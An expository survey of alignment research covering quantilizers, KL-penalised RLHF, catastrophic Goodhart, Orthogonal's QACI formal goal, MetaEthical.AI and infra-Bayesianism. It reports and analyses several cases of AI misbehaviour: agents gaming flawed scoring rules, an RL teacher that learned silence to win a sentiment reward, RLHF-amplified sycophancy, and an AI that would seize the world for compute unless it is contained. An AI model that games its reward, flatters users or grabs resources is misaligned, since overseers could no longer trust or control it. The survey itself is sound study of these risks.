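Taylor's bound limits harm, but a designer also wants to know whether the quantilizer will do better than a simple imitator. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, split the true value of an action into the part the designer wrote down, U, and a hidden part, I. The designer doesn't know I but has demonstrations in which the average hidden loss is at most k, because a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake still shouldn't make it all the time.

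If the hidden part is never positive, so that actions can be worse than they look but not better, the quantilizer's true value is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term and makes the second one worse. Suppose that U is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the demonstrations and that k is 0.005. Pure imitation guarantees 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. With q = 0.1 the guarantee is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is the best available. With q = 0.01 it is 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so the harder optimisation has used up everything it gained. (Infrafunctions, from infra-Bayesian theory, generalise this way of choosing against the worst hidden loss.)

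Carey also showed that many obvious compromises between imitation and optimisation have no such guarantee. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to the demonstrations will usually settle on one action. If there are very many possible actions, each with a tiny base probability, that action could cause an enormous loss while barely changing the average loss over the demonstrations. The quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choices over many actions.

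The guarantee disappears if actions may also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of what people do has an unforeseeable long-run effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The demonstrations then have an average hidden loss of zero, and so does an imitator, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might rank the harmful half higher and average −1,000. Carey proved that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.

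In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argued that a fully general, autonomous AI is best modelled as able to do unlimited good or harm, because its actions could affect the whole future. Quantilization suits narrower tasks, where performing somewhat better than a person is enough. The designer must have captured everything important in either the utility function or the demonstrations, and the AI must not make rare but huge benefits less frequent. Some fairly common actions must also score much better than average, since otherwise there is no reason to depart from imitation. Carey considered it an open question whether any really important task meets these conditions.

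A similar condition appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that receive false rewards in some states of their environment. Its quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If a fraction f of the states have corrupt rewards, the threshold is 1 − √f, or 0.9 when f is 1%. The agent's average loss compared with the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero as f does. The method works when states with truly high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

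Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line on a hill but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points, which the designer didn't want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the top-scoring human runs, and compared them with a network that imitated all the human runs and with agents trained to maximise the score.

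The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks but did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q were not substantially better than the imitator. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator, even though one of these, pinball, was the only task whose hidden losses met the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these were small networks trained on limited data. There were only 380 recorded games of pinball, so keeping the best tenth left 38 to learn from.

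### Best-of-n sampling and divergence penalties

Developers of language models already use a method similar to quantilization. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same request, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the model writes answer a with probability γ(a) on each try, the probability that a appears among the n samples, and so can be selected, is at most nγ(a). The expected value of any non-negative cost is therefore at most n times what it would be with a single sample.

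Best-of-100 has the same worst-case bound as a 0.01-quantilizer, but the quantilizer's choices are better on average, at 0.5% of the way down the ranking compared with about 1% for best-of-100. An agent can closely approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 samples and picking at random from the best 100.

Sampling becomes impractical when q is tiny. With a q of one in a billion, the agent would need billions of samples for each decision. It would instead have to search for good actions directly, and there is no obvious efficient way to do that while keeping each action's probability under its cap. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

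The connection with sampling also gives a way to measure optimisation. Picking one of 1,024 samples takes ten bits of information, so a quantilizer with a q of about one in 1,000 has roughly the power of a perfect optimiser that can send only a ten-bit message. This has led to the criticism that quantilization is just another form of an old proposal to restrict an AI's output. The criticism is fair about the amount of optimisation, but the base distribution does add something, because it determines what each possible message would do.

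Developers also limit optimisation during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings train a reward model, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep it from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. If π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers and π is the new one, the divergence is

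KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

This is the average, over the answers that the new model gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training maximises the expected reward r minus β times the divergence. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best possible result is the original distribution with each answer reweighted by an exponential of its reward:

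π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in its top group by the same amount, while the exponential puts no such limit on the increase. If one answer scores 20β more than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

A limit on the divergence is much weaker than a cap on how much each action's probability can rise. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000, has a divergence of 10 nats from its base distribution, and it can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 2.2%. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that risk to about 76% by using all of the divergence to make that one event more likely.

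A constraint can also target a specific fault, such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers policies constrained to be no more sycophantic, on average, than the model they started from. This limits sycophancy far more tightly than a quantilizer would, since a quantilizer could let it increase by a factor of up to 1/q. The constraint doesn't protect against faults that nobody has thought to measure.

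### Heavy-tailed errors

The frequency of very large errors also affects how well a divergence penalty works. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential as the values get larger. Financial returns are an example.

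If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get a huge measured reward with almost no divergence by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with a very large error. Suppose that under the original model the error exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t³, so that it exceeds one million in one output in 10¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. With a larger t, the policy can get the same gain with even less divergence. Its true value is practically the same as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although their theorem shows that the optimisation is useless, not that it is necessarily harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that long-tailed errors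 can also make optimising a measure counterproductive.

By contrast, if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for an agent that picks at random from all the outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. Such an agent is almost exactly a quantilizer, with a higher threshold corresponding to a smaller q. When the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base distribution, because nearly all the selected outputs passed the threshold due to their errors. Under these conditions a very small q is a poor choice, because the permitted harm grows in proportion to 1/q while the benefit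 vanishes.

They examined two publicly available reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and 16,000 sequences written by a version of Llama, Meta's language model. The scores mostly followed something like a bell curve, which has light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the trick described above wouldn't be worthwhile. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and newer reward models could behave differently.

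Besides having light tails, the errors must be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't independent. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Far enough up the ranking, almost every answer will be a middling one whose error raised its score. Earlier experiments found that optimising reward models too hard lowers the true quality of the answers, and the researchers suspect that this kind of dependence explains it.

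### A base distribution learned from people

So far we have assumed that the designer already has the base distribution. In practice, a network would learn it from records of what people did. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that keeping an AI close to such a network doesn't guarantee that it will behave like those people.

A network that has never seen people do something can't be sure that they never would. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the network gives it a probability of one in a million. The network still predicts people almost perfectly, but an agent that multiplies this probability by 10,000 takes the action 1% of the time. Multiplying the true probability, which is zero, would still have given zero.

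Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem persists however much data the network has. Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event, then maximise the agent's reward from that point on. The existing data fit both versions equally well, so if the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its weight relative to the original stays at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, while the divergence over the rest of its lifetime is at most about Δ bits. As the data grow, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but there are always others that are.

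The theorem is about divergence limits, but its argument also applies to quantilizers. If Δ is 20, the learned distribution gives the reward-maximising policy a probability of at least about one in a million after the event. A quantilizer over whole policies could choose that policy every time if its q were smaller than that probability.

Real networks are not ideal learners, so Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in Mixtral, a language model that had not been through RLHF. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation to 10 nats in one condition and 20 in the other.

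The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher led to a silent student and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5, higher than many real replies would have scored. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, when the agent switched to silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time.

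An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is apologising for bothering them. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model imitating them. The experiment shows an agent using a small allowance to adopt a pattern that the imitated people would have avoided. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

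Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic kind of imitation. The learner keeps a set of leading hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true description of people is in the set, the learner never overestimates how likely they are to take an action, so a quantilizer whose caps came from this learner would be at most 1/q times as likely as people to take any given action. The agent would need help less often over time. But nobody had a practical way to build such a learner when Cohen and colleagues wrote, and they were reluctant to recommend the obvious approximation, a group of separately trained networks, where a catastrophe is possible.

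Even a perfect copy of human behaviour would leave other risks. The records come from many people, some of them dishonest. If one demonstrator in 10,000 commits fraud and fraud always produces results in the top 1%, then a quantilizer with q = 0.01 commits fraud one time in 100. People also act slowly, among colleagues who catch their mistakes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes a million separate decisions a day could cause a catastrophe every ten days on average, even if only one human action in a billion is catastrophic.

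The defence against delegation also weakens as people's habits change. Taylor's quantilizer avoids handing its task to a maximiser if people would find that bizarre. But engineers now hand much of their work to AI agents, so delegation would be quite ordinary in a base distribution drawn from their current behaviour.

### Recursive quantilizers and aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer needs a utility function to rank actions, and it only limits the damage when that function is wrong. Abram Demski proposed recursive quantilizers in 2018, and returned to them in 2020, to try to let people correct the function as well. People give feedback on the standards for judging actions, and on the standards for judging those standards. The system also quantilizes when it chooses among standards, so that it doesn't adopt a very strange one merely because it fits the feedback best. The chosen standards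 then help to evaluate the next set of candidates.

The difficulty with repeated decisions also arises here. If each round starts from the distribution the previous round produced, five rounds with q = 0.1 allow a total factor of 100,000. Starting each round from the original base distribution keeps the factor at 10, but by then the standard used for ranking may be far from anything people would endorse, and the bound holds however bad the ranking is.

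The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig proposed in 2023, drops both maximisation and the base distribution. Its aspiration-based agents aim to meet a target, such as producing 40 units of something on average, and have no reason to exceed it. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve afterwards. Suppose one action leaves a range of 0 to 30 and another leaves 50 to 90. The agent can toss a coin to choose between them, aiming for 20 after the first and 60 after the second, which averages 40. It then takes 20 or 60 as its new target and repeats the process at the next step.

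There are usually many ways to hit a moderate target, so the agent's designers can have it prefer plans with small side effects or predictable results. This suits tasks for which people know how much is enough. But without a base distribution, nothing caps the probability of a bizarre action, and a disastrous plan can produce exactly 40 units as easily as a sensible one. The calculated ranges also depend on the agent's model of the world. An aspiration-based agent is therefore only as safe as the criteria its designers write for choosing among plans.

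## QACI and other goals written as mathematics

Quantilizers limit how hard an AI pursues a goal because the goal may be wrong. Tamsin Leake instead looked for a goal that would lead to good worlds however hard an AI pursued it. Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a European non-profit organisation to work on this, with QACI as its main project. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), published under a name Leake uses online, set out the organisation's plan to develop a formal goal and then build an AI that takes it as input.

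Leake calls a goal of this kind eventually aligned, meaning that above some level of capability c₀, any system pursuing it will produce a good outcome. Continuous alignment requires the outcome to be acceptable at every level, including those below c₀, where an AI may be able to do damage but not yet able to work out what its goal requires. Leake thought developers might close the gap between eventual and continuous alignment by controlling the order in which the AI acquires its abilities.

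An eventually aligned goal works from some level of capability upwards, so developers would have to be sure the AI had passed that level before launching it. Training on human approval, by contrast, may work up to some level and fail once the AI can mislead the people who rate it.

### A question, a week and an answer

QACI's formula refers to the conclusions a particular person would reach about human values after a very long time to think, rather than defining those values itself. It identifies that person through files on a computer. Orthogonal's researchers argued that a long random file is easier to point to mathematically than a diamond, because it is pure information and depends less on any particular theory of physics. For example, an AI that stopped explaining heat as a fluid called caloric and began explaining it as the motion of molecules would still find the same ones and zeros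 on the disk.

Leake describes the following arrangement:

1. Some time before the AI runs, a program fills a file on someone's computer with random data. This is the question file, q.
2. The person opens the file at once. In reality it contains noise, so there is nothing to answer.
3. If the file had contained a readable question, the person would have worked on it for about a week and saved an answer file, r.
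4. Developers later launch the AI, whose goal depends on what the person would have written.

The week between the two files is the question-answer counterfactual interval. It ends before the AI is launched, so the AI can't influence it. An AI that could question a living person might manipulate that person, or tamper with the reply, to make its own task easier. *QACI the problem of blob location causality* therefore requires q < r < G, where G is the AI and < means "comes causally before".

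The person's answers eventually produce a score for each action. The AI outputs one action, such as a command for a Linux computer, and then halts. Leake expects this action would almost certainly build and launch a better AI.

### How the formula finds a file

Leake worked out the mathematics with Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. They consider every world that a universal quantum computer could run. A hypothesis begins with a starting program, α, which consists of an initial state and the rules for how it develops. Simpler starting programs get more weight. Weight also declines quadratically with time, so a state that the computer reaches after n steps has weight roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1)².

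After a million steps the weight is about one in a trillion. If it halved at every step instead, it would be about one in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and a world as old as ours would count for almost nothing. Leake admits that the exact power is a choice, since any power above one gives a finite total.

To find a file in such a world, the formula uses pairs of programs, f and g. Let ω be the complete state of the world at one moment, b the file, and τ everything else in the world. Then

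f(ω) = (b, τ) and g(b′, τ) = ω′.

The program f separates the file from the rest of the world. The program g combines the rest of the world with a different file b′ of the same length, which gives the counterfactual world ω′.

In an invented world of only eight bits, 01101100, the file could be the first four bits. Then f splits the world into the file, b = 0110, and the rest, τ = 1100. To replace the file with b′ = 1011, g joins b′ to τ and produces 10111100. In a world like ours, f would also have to describe how to get from the state of every particle to the contents of one file on one disk.

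A dishonest f could have the file's contents written into it and return them without examining the world. Leake and Persson exclude this by requiring f to recover any other file that g inserts, so that f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every b′. Each remaining way of finding the file gets a weight:

weight(f, g, ω) = K(f, g) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of S(ω, ω′)/T.

K(f, g) is larger for simpler pairs of programs. It adds up 1/(2^L(n + 1))² over every program of length L bits that produces the pair after n steps, and then scales the results to total one. One extra bit of length therefore divides a program's contribution by four. The term δ(ω) is the weight of that moment in the hypothesis, and T is the time that f and g take to run. S measures how much history the real and altered worlds share:

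S(ω, ω′) = Σ P(ω₀) P(ω | ω₀) P(ω′ | ω₀),

where the sum covers all earlier states ω₀, P(ω₀) is the weight of the earlier state, and the other two factors are the weights it gives to the real and altered worlds among its futures. A pair of programs that changed the file by rewriting the whole of history would score poorly.

### From answers to a score

Finding the answer needs an extra precaution. Short strings of bits turn up everywhere by chance, so the formula would otherwise favour whichever answers were easiest to find. The person therefore has to sign each answer:

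Sign(r, q′) = H(r, q′) ∥ r.

Here q′ is the counterfactual question, ∥ joins two strings, and H is a hash, a string that a fixed procedure computes from the answer and the question. Leake and Persson make the hash 2³¹ bits long, or about 270 megabytes. A signed answer should exist only where somebody has deliberately made one.

People must be able to compute the hash in practice, but Leake and Persson also require that the AI be unable to compute it, even with superintelligent tricks. Their example is a hash that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones. Nobody has proved that quantum computers can efficiently do anything ordinary ones can't, so meeting the requirement this way depends on a conjecture as well as on the confinement.

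The weight of an answer is then

A(r | q′) = Σ weight(f, g, ω),

where the sum covers every way of finding Sign(r, q′) in the futures of the world that contains q′ in place of q. For each pair of programs, only the moments with the most weight count. They should be the earliest ones, before any later AI has had time to forge an answer.

Two more files help to identify the right world. One dates from before the question and the other from between the question and the AI's launch. They might contain an explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. With these in place, the score of an action a is

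Score(a) = Σ w(h) Σ P(u | h) u(a).

The first sum covers every hypothesis h about the world and the positions of the files in it, and w(h) is that hypothesis's weight. The second sum covers every scoring function u, which gives each action a number from 0 to 1. P(u | h) is the share of the answers in that world that yield u. Because these are shares, a world isn't penalised for having answers that are hard to find.

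### One question from start to finish

Suppose the person is a researcher called Ana. The first counterfactual question is "return a good scoring of actions", followed by enough zeros to fill the file. Random data would begin with those 32 characters about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, so Ana can infer that she is in the counterfactual and that her answer may help decide what a powerful AI does.

A week is far too short to decide how to score every possible action, but Ana may answer with any mathematical expression, including one that contains the query A itself. She spends the week making notes and returns an expression that puts them into a new question file. A second Ana opens that file at the same moment of the same week, remembers nothing of the first one's work, and continues from the notes. After 5,000 such weeks, almost a century of work, the last Ana returns a finished scoring function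 u.

The chain can branch. If Ana worries about accidents, she can send the same question to several copies of herself and have the next copy compare their replies. She can also have a result inserted even if no real computer could calculate it, because the expression only has to define it. Leake compares this to having a mathematical oracle. The formula leaves out any answer that isn't valid mathematics of the right kind and uses the others.

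The AI receives the formula, estimates which action would score highest at the end of the chain without running any of these weeks, and outputs that action.

The outcome will be good only if the prior favours the real world, the formula locates the real files, the altered world fairly represents what would have happened, and Ana deliberates well. The goal is written in mathematics, but the claim that it leads to good worlds is not a theorem.

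The counterfactual is more natural in some theories of physics than in others. If the file's random bits come from a quantum process and the many-worlds interpretation is right, the question actually appears in some branch of the universe. In a deterministic universe with only one history, the file could differ only if something earlier had differed, and the formula would have to specify which earlier changes to allow.

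### Estimating what nobody can compute

The most common objection is that no computer could simulate the universe from its beginning to find out what Ana would write. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that this is unnecessary because a highly capable AI will understand human values anyway, whether or not it shares them. The formula only has to point to those values, just as someone can refer to the contents of a closed box without knowing what they are.

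Leake has a similar answer. It would take the entire history of the universe to calculate whether a friend is now thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle, but anyone can make a good guess. An AI could use the same kind of evidence people use to guess, and ask people for help.

This answers the objection that the goal can't be computed, but the AI's estimates may still be poor. People learn to guess their friends' thoughts partly by finding out when they were wrong. The AI couldn't check its estimates of Score(a) this way, because nobody could ever calculate the true value.

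A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked how the AI would avoid a catastrophic mistake while it was still too weak to understand its goal fully but confident enough to act. This is the gap between eventual and continuous alignment. The author suggested adapting a "Hippocratic principle", roughly a rule against making things worse, but had not worked out a version for QACI.

Scoring actions may help a little. Researchers at Orthogonal said that a weaker system could output something modest, such as a textbook or readable advice on ending the immediate danger. A commenter on Leake's dialogue thought that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all, and preferred a system whose capability people could raise gradually and only as far as necessary. Such a system might end the danger directly, for example through biotechnology or computer security. The commenter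 considered this easier than solving the remaining alignment problems and building a successor.

### Hostile hypotheses

The score is an average over many hypotheses, some of which will locate the wrong files. Leake distinguishes naive mislocations, where the formula picks out something irrelevant by chance, from adversarial ones, where somebody has planted files so that the formula picks them out. Naive mislocations should be fairly harmless, because unrelated scoring functions tend to cancel out.

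An attacker's functions would all favour the same action. Suppose Ana's function gives the best action 0.9 and the attacker's preferred action 0.1, while the attacker's function gives its own preference 1 and everything else 0. With a share h of the total weight, the attacker wins if

0.1(1 − h) + h > 0.9(1 − h),

which requires h to be more than about 44%. But if Ana had given the attacker's preferred action 0.8, a share of just over 9% would be enough.

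The attackers could be alien superintelligences or AIs built on Earth after the question file was created. Leake worries that an alien AI might forge the files by brute force. It doesn't need to know what they contain, since a quantum random number generator will produce the right bits in some branch of the universe. For a file of n bits, that branch has only 1/2ⁿ of the weight. But the real question file also came from a random generator, so its branch may have just as little weight, and the attacker can run its generator many times.

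The observation files make the forgery harder because the attacker has to match them too. Leake was not sure this would be enough and wanted someone who knew more physics to look into it. Another possible defence replaces the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is meant to reduce the influence of functions that make threats. Leake also suggested giving each scoring function a limited number of votes to spread among the actions, and hoped that the people in the intervals would find a decision theory that made hostile hypotheses less of a concern.

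These defences all depend on how much weight attackers have under the prior, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Evidence usually corrects a poor prior over time, but this AI acts only once and can't observe which world's answers it should have trusted, so an error here would be worse than an ordinary error in a prior.

### The people in the intervals

Ana may have an accident, have a breakdown on discovering that she exists only in a hypothesis, or be wrong. If each interval fails with probability 0.1% and the failures are independent, a chain of 1,000 intervals has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Using three copies at each step and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong majority anywhere in the chain to about 0.3%.

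But the failures wouldn't be independent, since every interval starts at the same moment with the same person. If Ana has a blind spot, all her copies have it. If a company is about to release a dangerous AI that week, it may do so in nearly every interval. Ana might also decide that the quickest way to answer the question was to launch an AI herself. An accident usually leaves no answer, which the next Ana can notice, but a hostile AI could write and sign a convincing answer. Leake's list of open problems includes making the intervals resistant to someone launching an unaligned superintelligence inside them.

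It also matters who Ana is. The commenter who worried about early mistakes asked what would happen if the person were Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. *The formal goal is a pointer* gave a 60% chance that nearly everyone would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough. Even if they would not, it argued, the likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The commenter replied that people could have said the same about Bankman-Fried before his fraud came to light.

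This seems to me a weak point of the scheme, or at least of that defence of it, because a 40% chance of being wrong is very high when the AI would act on the result with full force.

 

The commenter wouldn't trust even a version of themselves who had been handed control of the universe, and preferred to point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust. QACI could partly accommodate this, because Leake expects a reasonable person to answer with a procedure that lets people go on reflecting and choosing, rather than a fixed list of preferences. But whoever was in the interval would still choose the procedure.

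### Giving an AI the goal

Orthogonal published much less about the second half of its plan. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends QACI, but its author had no idea how Leake planned to train an AI to pursue it. Current training methods reward a model for outputs that people or programs can evaluate. Developers could train a model on mathematical problems with known answers and hope it would try equally hard to estimate Score(a), but they couldn't test whether it did.

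The AI would also need strong containment. Leake says it would optimize only the score of its output, so if it could, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its estimate. The formula protects people only from the action that the AI outputs, so the AI's developers would have to block every other way it could affect the world. Leake considers this narrower and hopefully easier than building an AI whose goals include everything people value.

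The secrecy was deliberate. One commenter pointed out that an AI that could estimate what happens in hypothetical universes could probably also design dangerous technology. Leake asked people with ideas for building such an AI not to publish them. That may be prudent, but it means outsiders can't judge half of the plan.

### Other formal goals

Leake uses the phrase "true name" for a mathematical definition that captures an informal concept exactly. Each proposal for a formal goal needs different ones:

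| Proposal | What the AI would do | What the mathematics must define |
|---|---|---|
| QACI | Take the action that a person would score highest after long reflection | A file in a causal world, and the same world with a different file |
| MetaEthical.AI | Do what people's own deepest standards imply | The decision procedure in a brain, what its contents refer to, and correct reasoning from its standards |
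| Universal alignment test | Align itself in case its world is a simulation | A simulation and its parent universe, control over resources, and how to compare amounts of them |
| Insulated goal-programs | Run a program that should eventually contain good worlds | Running a program forwards |

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to define ethics directly. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The AI looks for a decision algorithm whose structure matches the causal processes in a person's brain. It favours algorithms that summarise the person's behaviour compactly and interpret the person charitably.

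The AI then has to work out what the parts of that algorithm refer to. Ku starts with sensations, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts from them, such as "the cause of this sensation". Finally, the AI identifies the standards people appeal to when they decide what to value, and follows the implications of those standards.

Ku criticised an earlier proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for simulating whole people, including their biases. The simulated people might become wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots or slowly go insane in such strange circumstances. QACI also relies on whole people, so the criticism applies to it too. MetaEthical.AI would follow only people's correct reasoning, but it needs a theory of what correct moral reasoning is. Another commenter preferred Christiano's design because it took fewer positions on such questions.

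It may also be impossible to read values from a brain alone. A thermostat opens or closes a switch, and nobody can tell whether its purpose is to warm or cool a room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that a brain can refer to outside things through descriptions of what causes its sensations. The critic answered that an observer who could predict every particle would not need beliefs and desires to explain behaviour. Any choice of the "best" explanation therefore depends on a standard, and the critic wanted the AI to use people's own standard.

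The universal alignment test, by a researcher known as plex, encourages an AI to align itself by presenting it with the hypothesis that it is in a simulation. The definitions the test needs suggest a bargain, in which a well-behaved AI could receive more resources from the parent universe than it could gather in its own. In the simplest version, an AI that thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of being tested would need a reward about a million times larger than what it gave up. The test avoids having to define human values or find a particular person, but a capable AI might conclude that nobody is testing it.

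Leake's insulated goal-programs need the least mathematics, since computer scientists already know how to define running a program. The difficulty is in choosing the program. Its authors would have to be confident that it eventually contains worlds worth living in, without being able to run it far enough to check. Nothing in the goal protects people outside the program either, and an AI that wanted to run it for as long as possible could have reason to turn their planet into computers. (Kosoy's PreDCA, which gave Leake several of the ideas in QACI, instead needs definitions of causality, agency and the AI's human predecessor.)

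### Orthogonal since 2023

Orthogonal announced its founding on 19 April 2023, according to GreaterWrong's *organization updates*, a list of forum posts. Leake expected significant progress within months to years and mentioned several researchers who intended to work full-time. The latest dated public discussion of QACI appears to be *The formal goal is a pointer*, from the end of April 2024. Orthogonal doesn't seem to have announced that it has closed or dropped the project, but there is no clear sign of work on QACI in 2026, so its current status is unknown. The problems on Leake's list have no widely known published solutions.

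## Infra-Bayesianism: guarantees when the true world is not among the AI's hypotheses

An AI with a formal goal such as QACI would have to estimate facts about the world, and its estimates could only be as good as the hypotheses it started with. Vanessa Kosoy, who works at the Technion in Israel and at CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), studies what an AI can still achieve when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to prove how an AI will behave as it learns about an unknown environment. The agenda's central theory is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel.

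### Why the true world is missing

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a prior probability, then shifts probability towards the ones that best predict what it observes. The standard guarantees assume realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses with nonzero prior probability is exactly true. In that case, an agent that follows a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) will eventually predict accurately.

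Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains why this assumption fails in practice. The world contains the agent's own computer and much else, so describing it exactly takes more computation than the agent can perform. Other agents make this harder. If Omega, a powerful predictor from decision theory's thought experiments, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob.

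A wrong hypothesis is sometimes good enough. Gelb imagines an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

If the flips simply alternate, the agent's probability for heads settles at one half, the best approximation available. But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. Its predictions keep swinging between about one third and two thirds, and they favour the wrong side at the start of every run.

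A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that a learner must be able to compute its hypotheses. In their example, a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group of points that all connect to one another or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell which one the function returns by asking about a network of n points that all connect, where the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such examples are contrived, and that a set of hypotheses that people could write down and an AI could feasibly learn is very unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

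### Credal sets and the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment undescribed by using a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to them. The set must include its boundary and every mixture of its members. Philosophers and statisticians used such sets long before Kosoy did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) recounts. Safeguarded AI also uses imprecise probability.

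Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet costs 0.45 and pays 1 on heads. A Bayesian who settles on 0.5 expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. An infra-Bayesian agent looks at the worst distribution in the set, under which the bet loses 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05 on average, and declines. In general, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

min E_P[r(a)],

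where r is the reward and the minimum covers every distribution P in the credal set.

This rule can accept uncertain bets together that it would reject separately. If a bet on tails is available at the same price, the agent buys both bets, because together they cost 0.90 and always pay 1, a certain gain of 0.10. Either bet alone has a worst-case expected gain of −0.05.

Worst-case choice is most useful against an opponent who can predict the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian who expects to be right half the time, so he thinks the bet is worth 5 cents. But Omega knows how Bob would answer both questions and asks one that he will get wrong whenever it can. Bob has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both,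 so his real expectation is

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

An infra-Bayesian agent called Ingrid has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Her worst-case payoff from betting is negative, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the trick if he believed that the right answer depended on the answer he gave, which Gelb considers an odd view of causality. He might instead learn to suspect this particular trick, but he would need a model of Omega, which Ingrid does not need.

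### Learning part of the world

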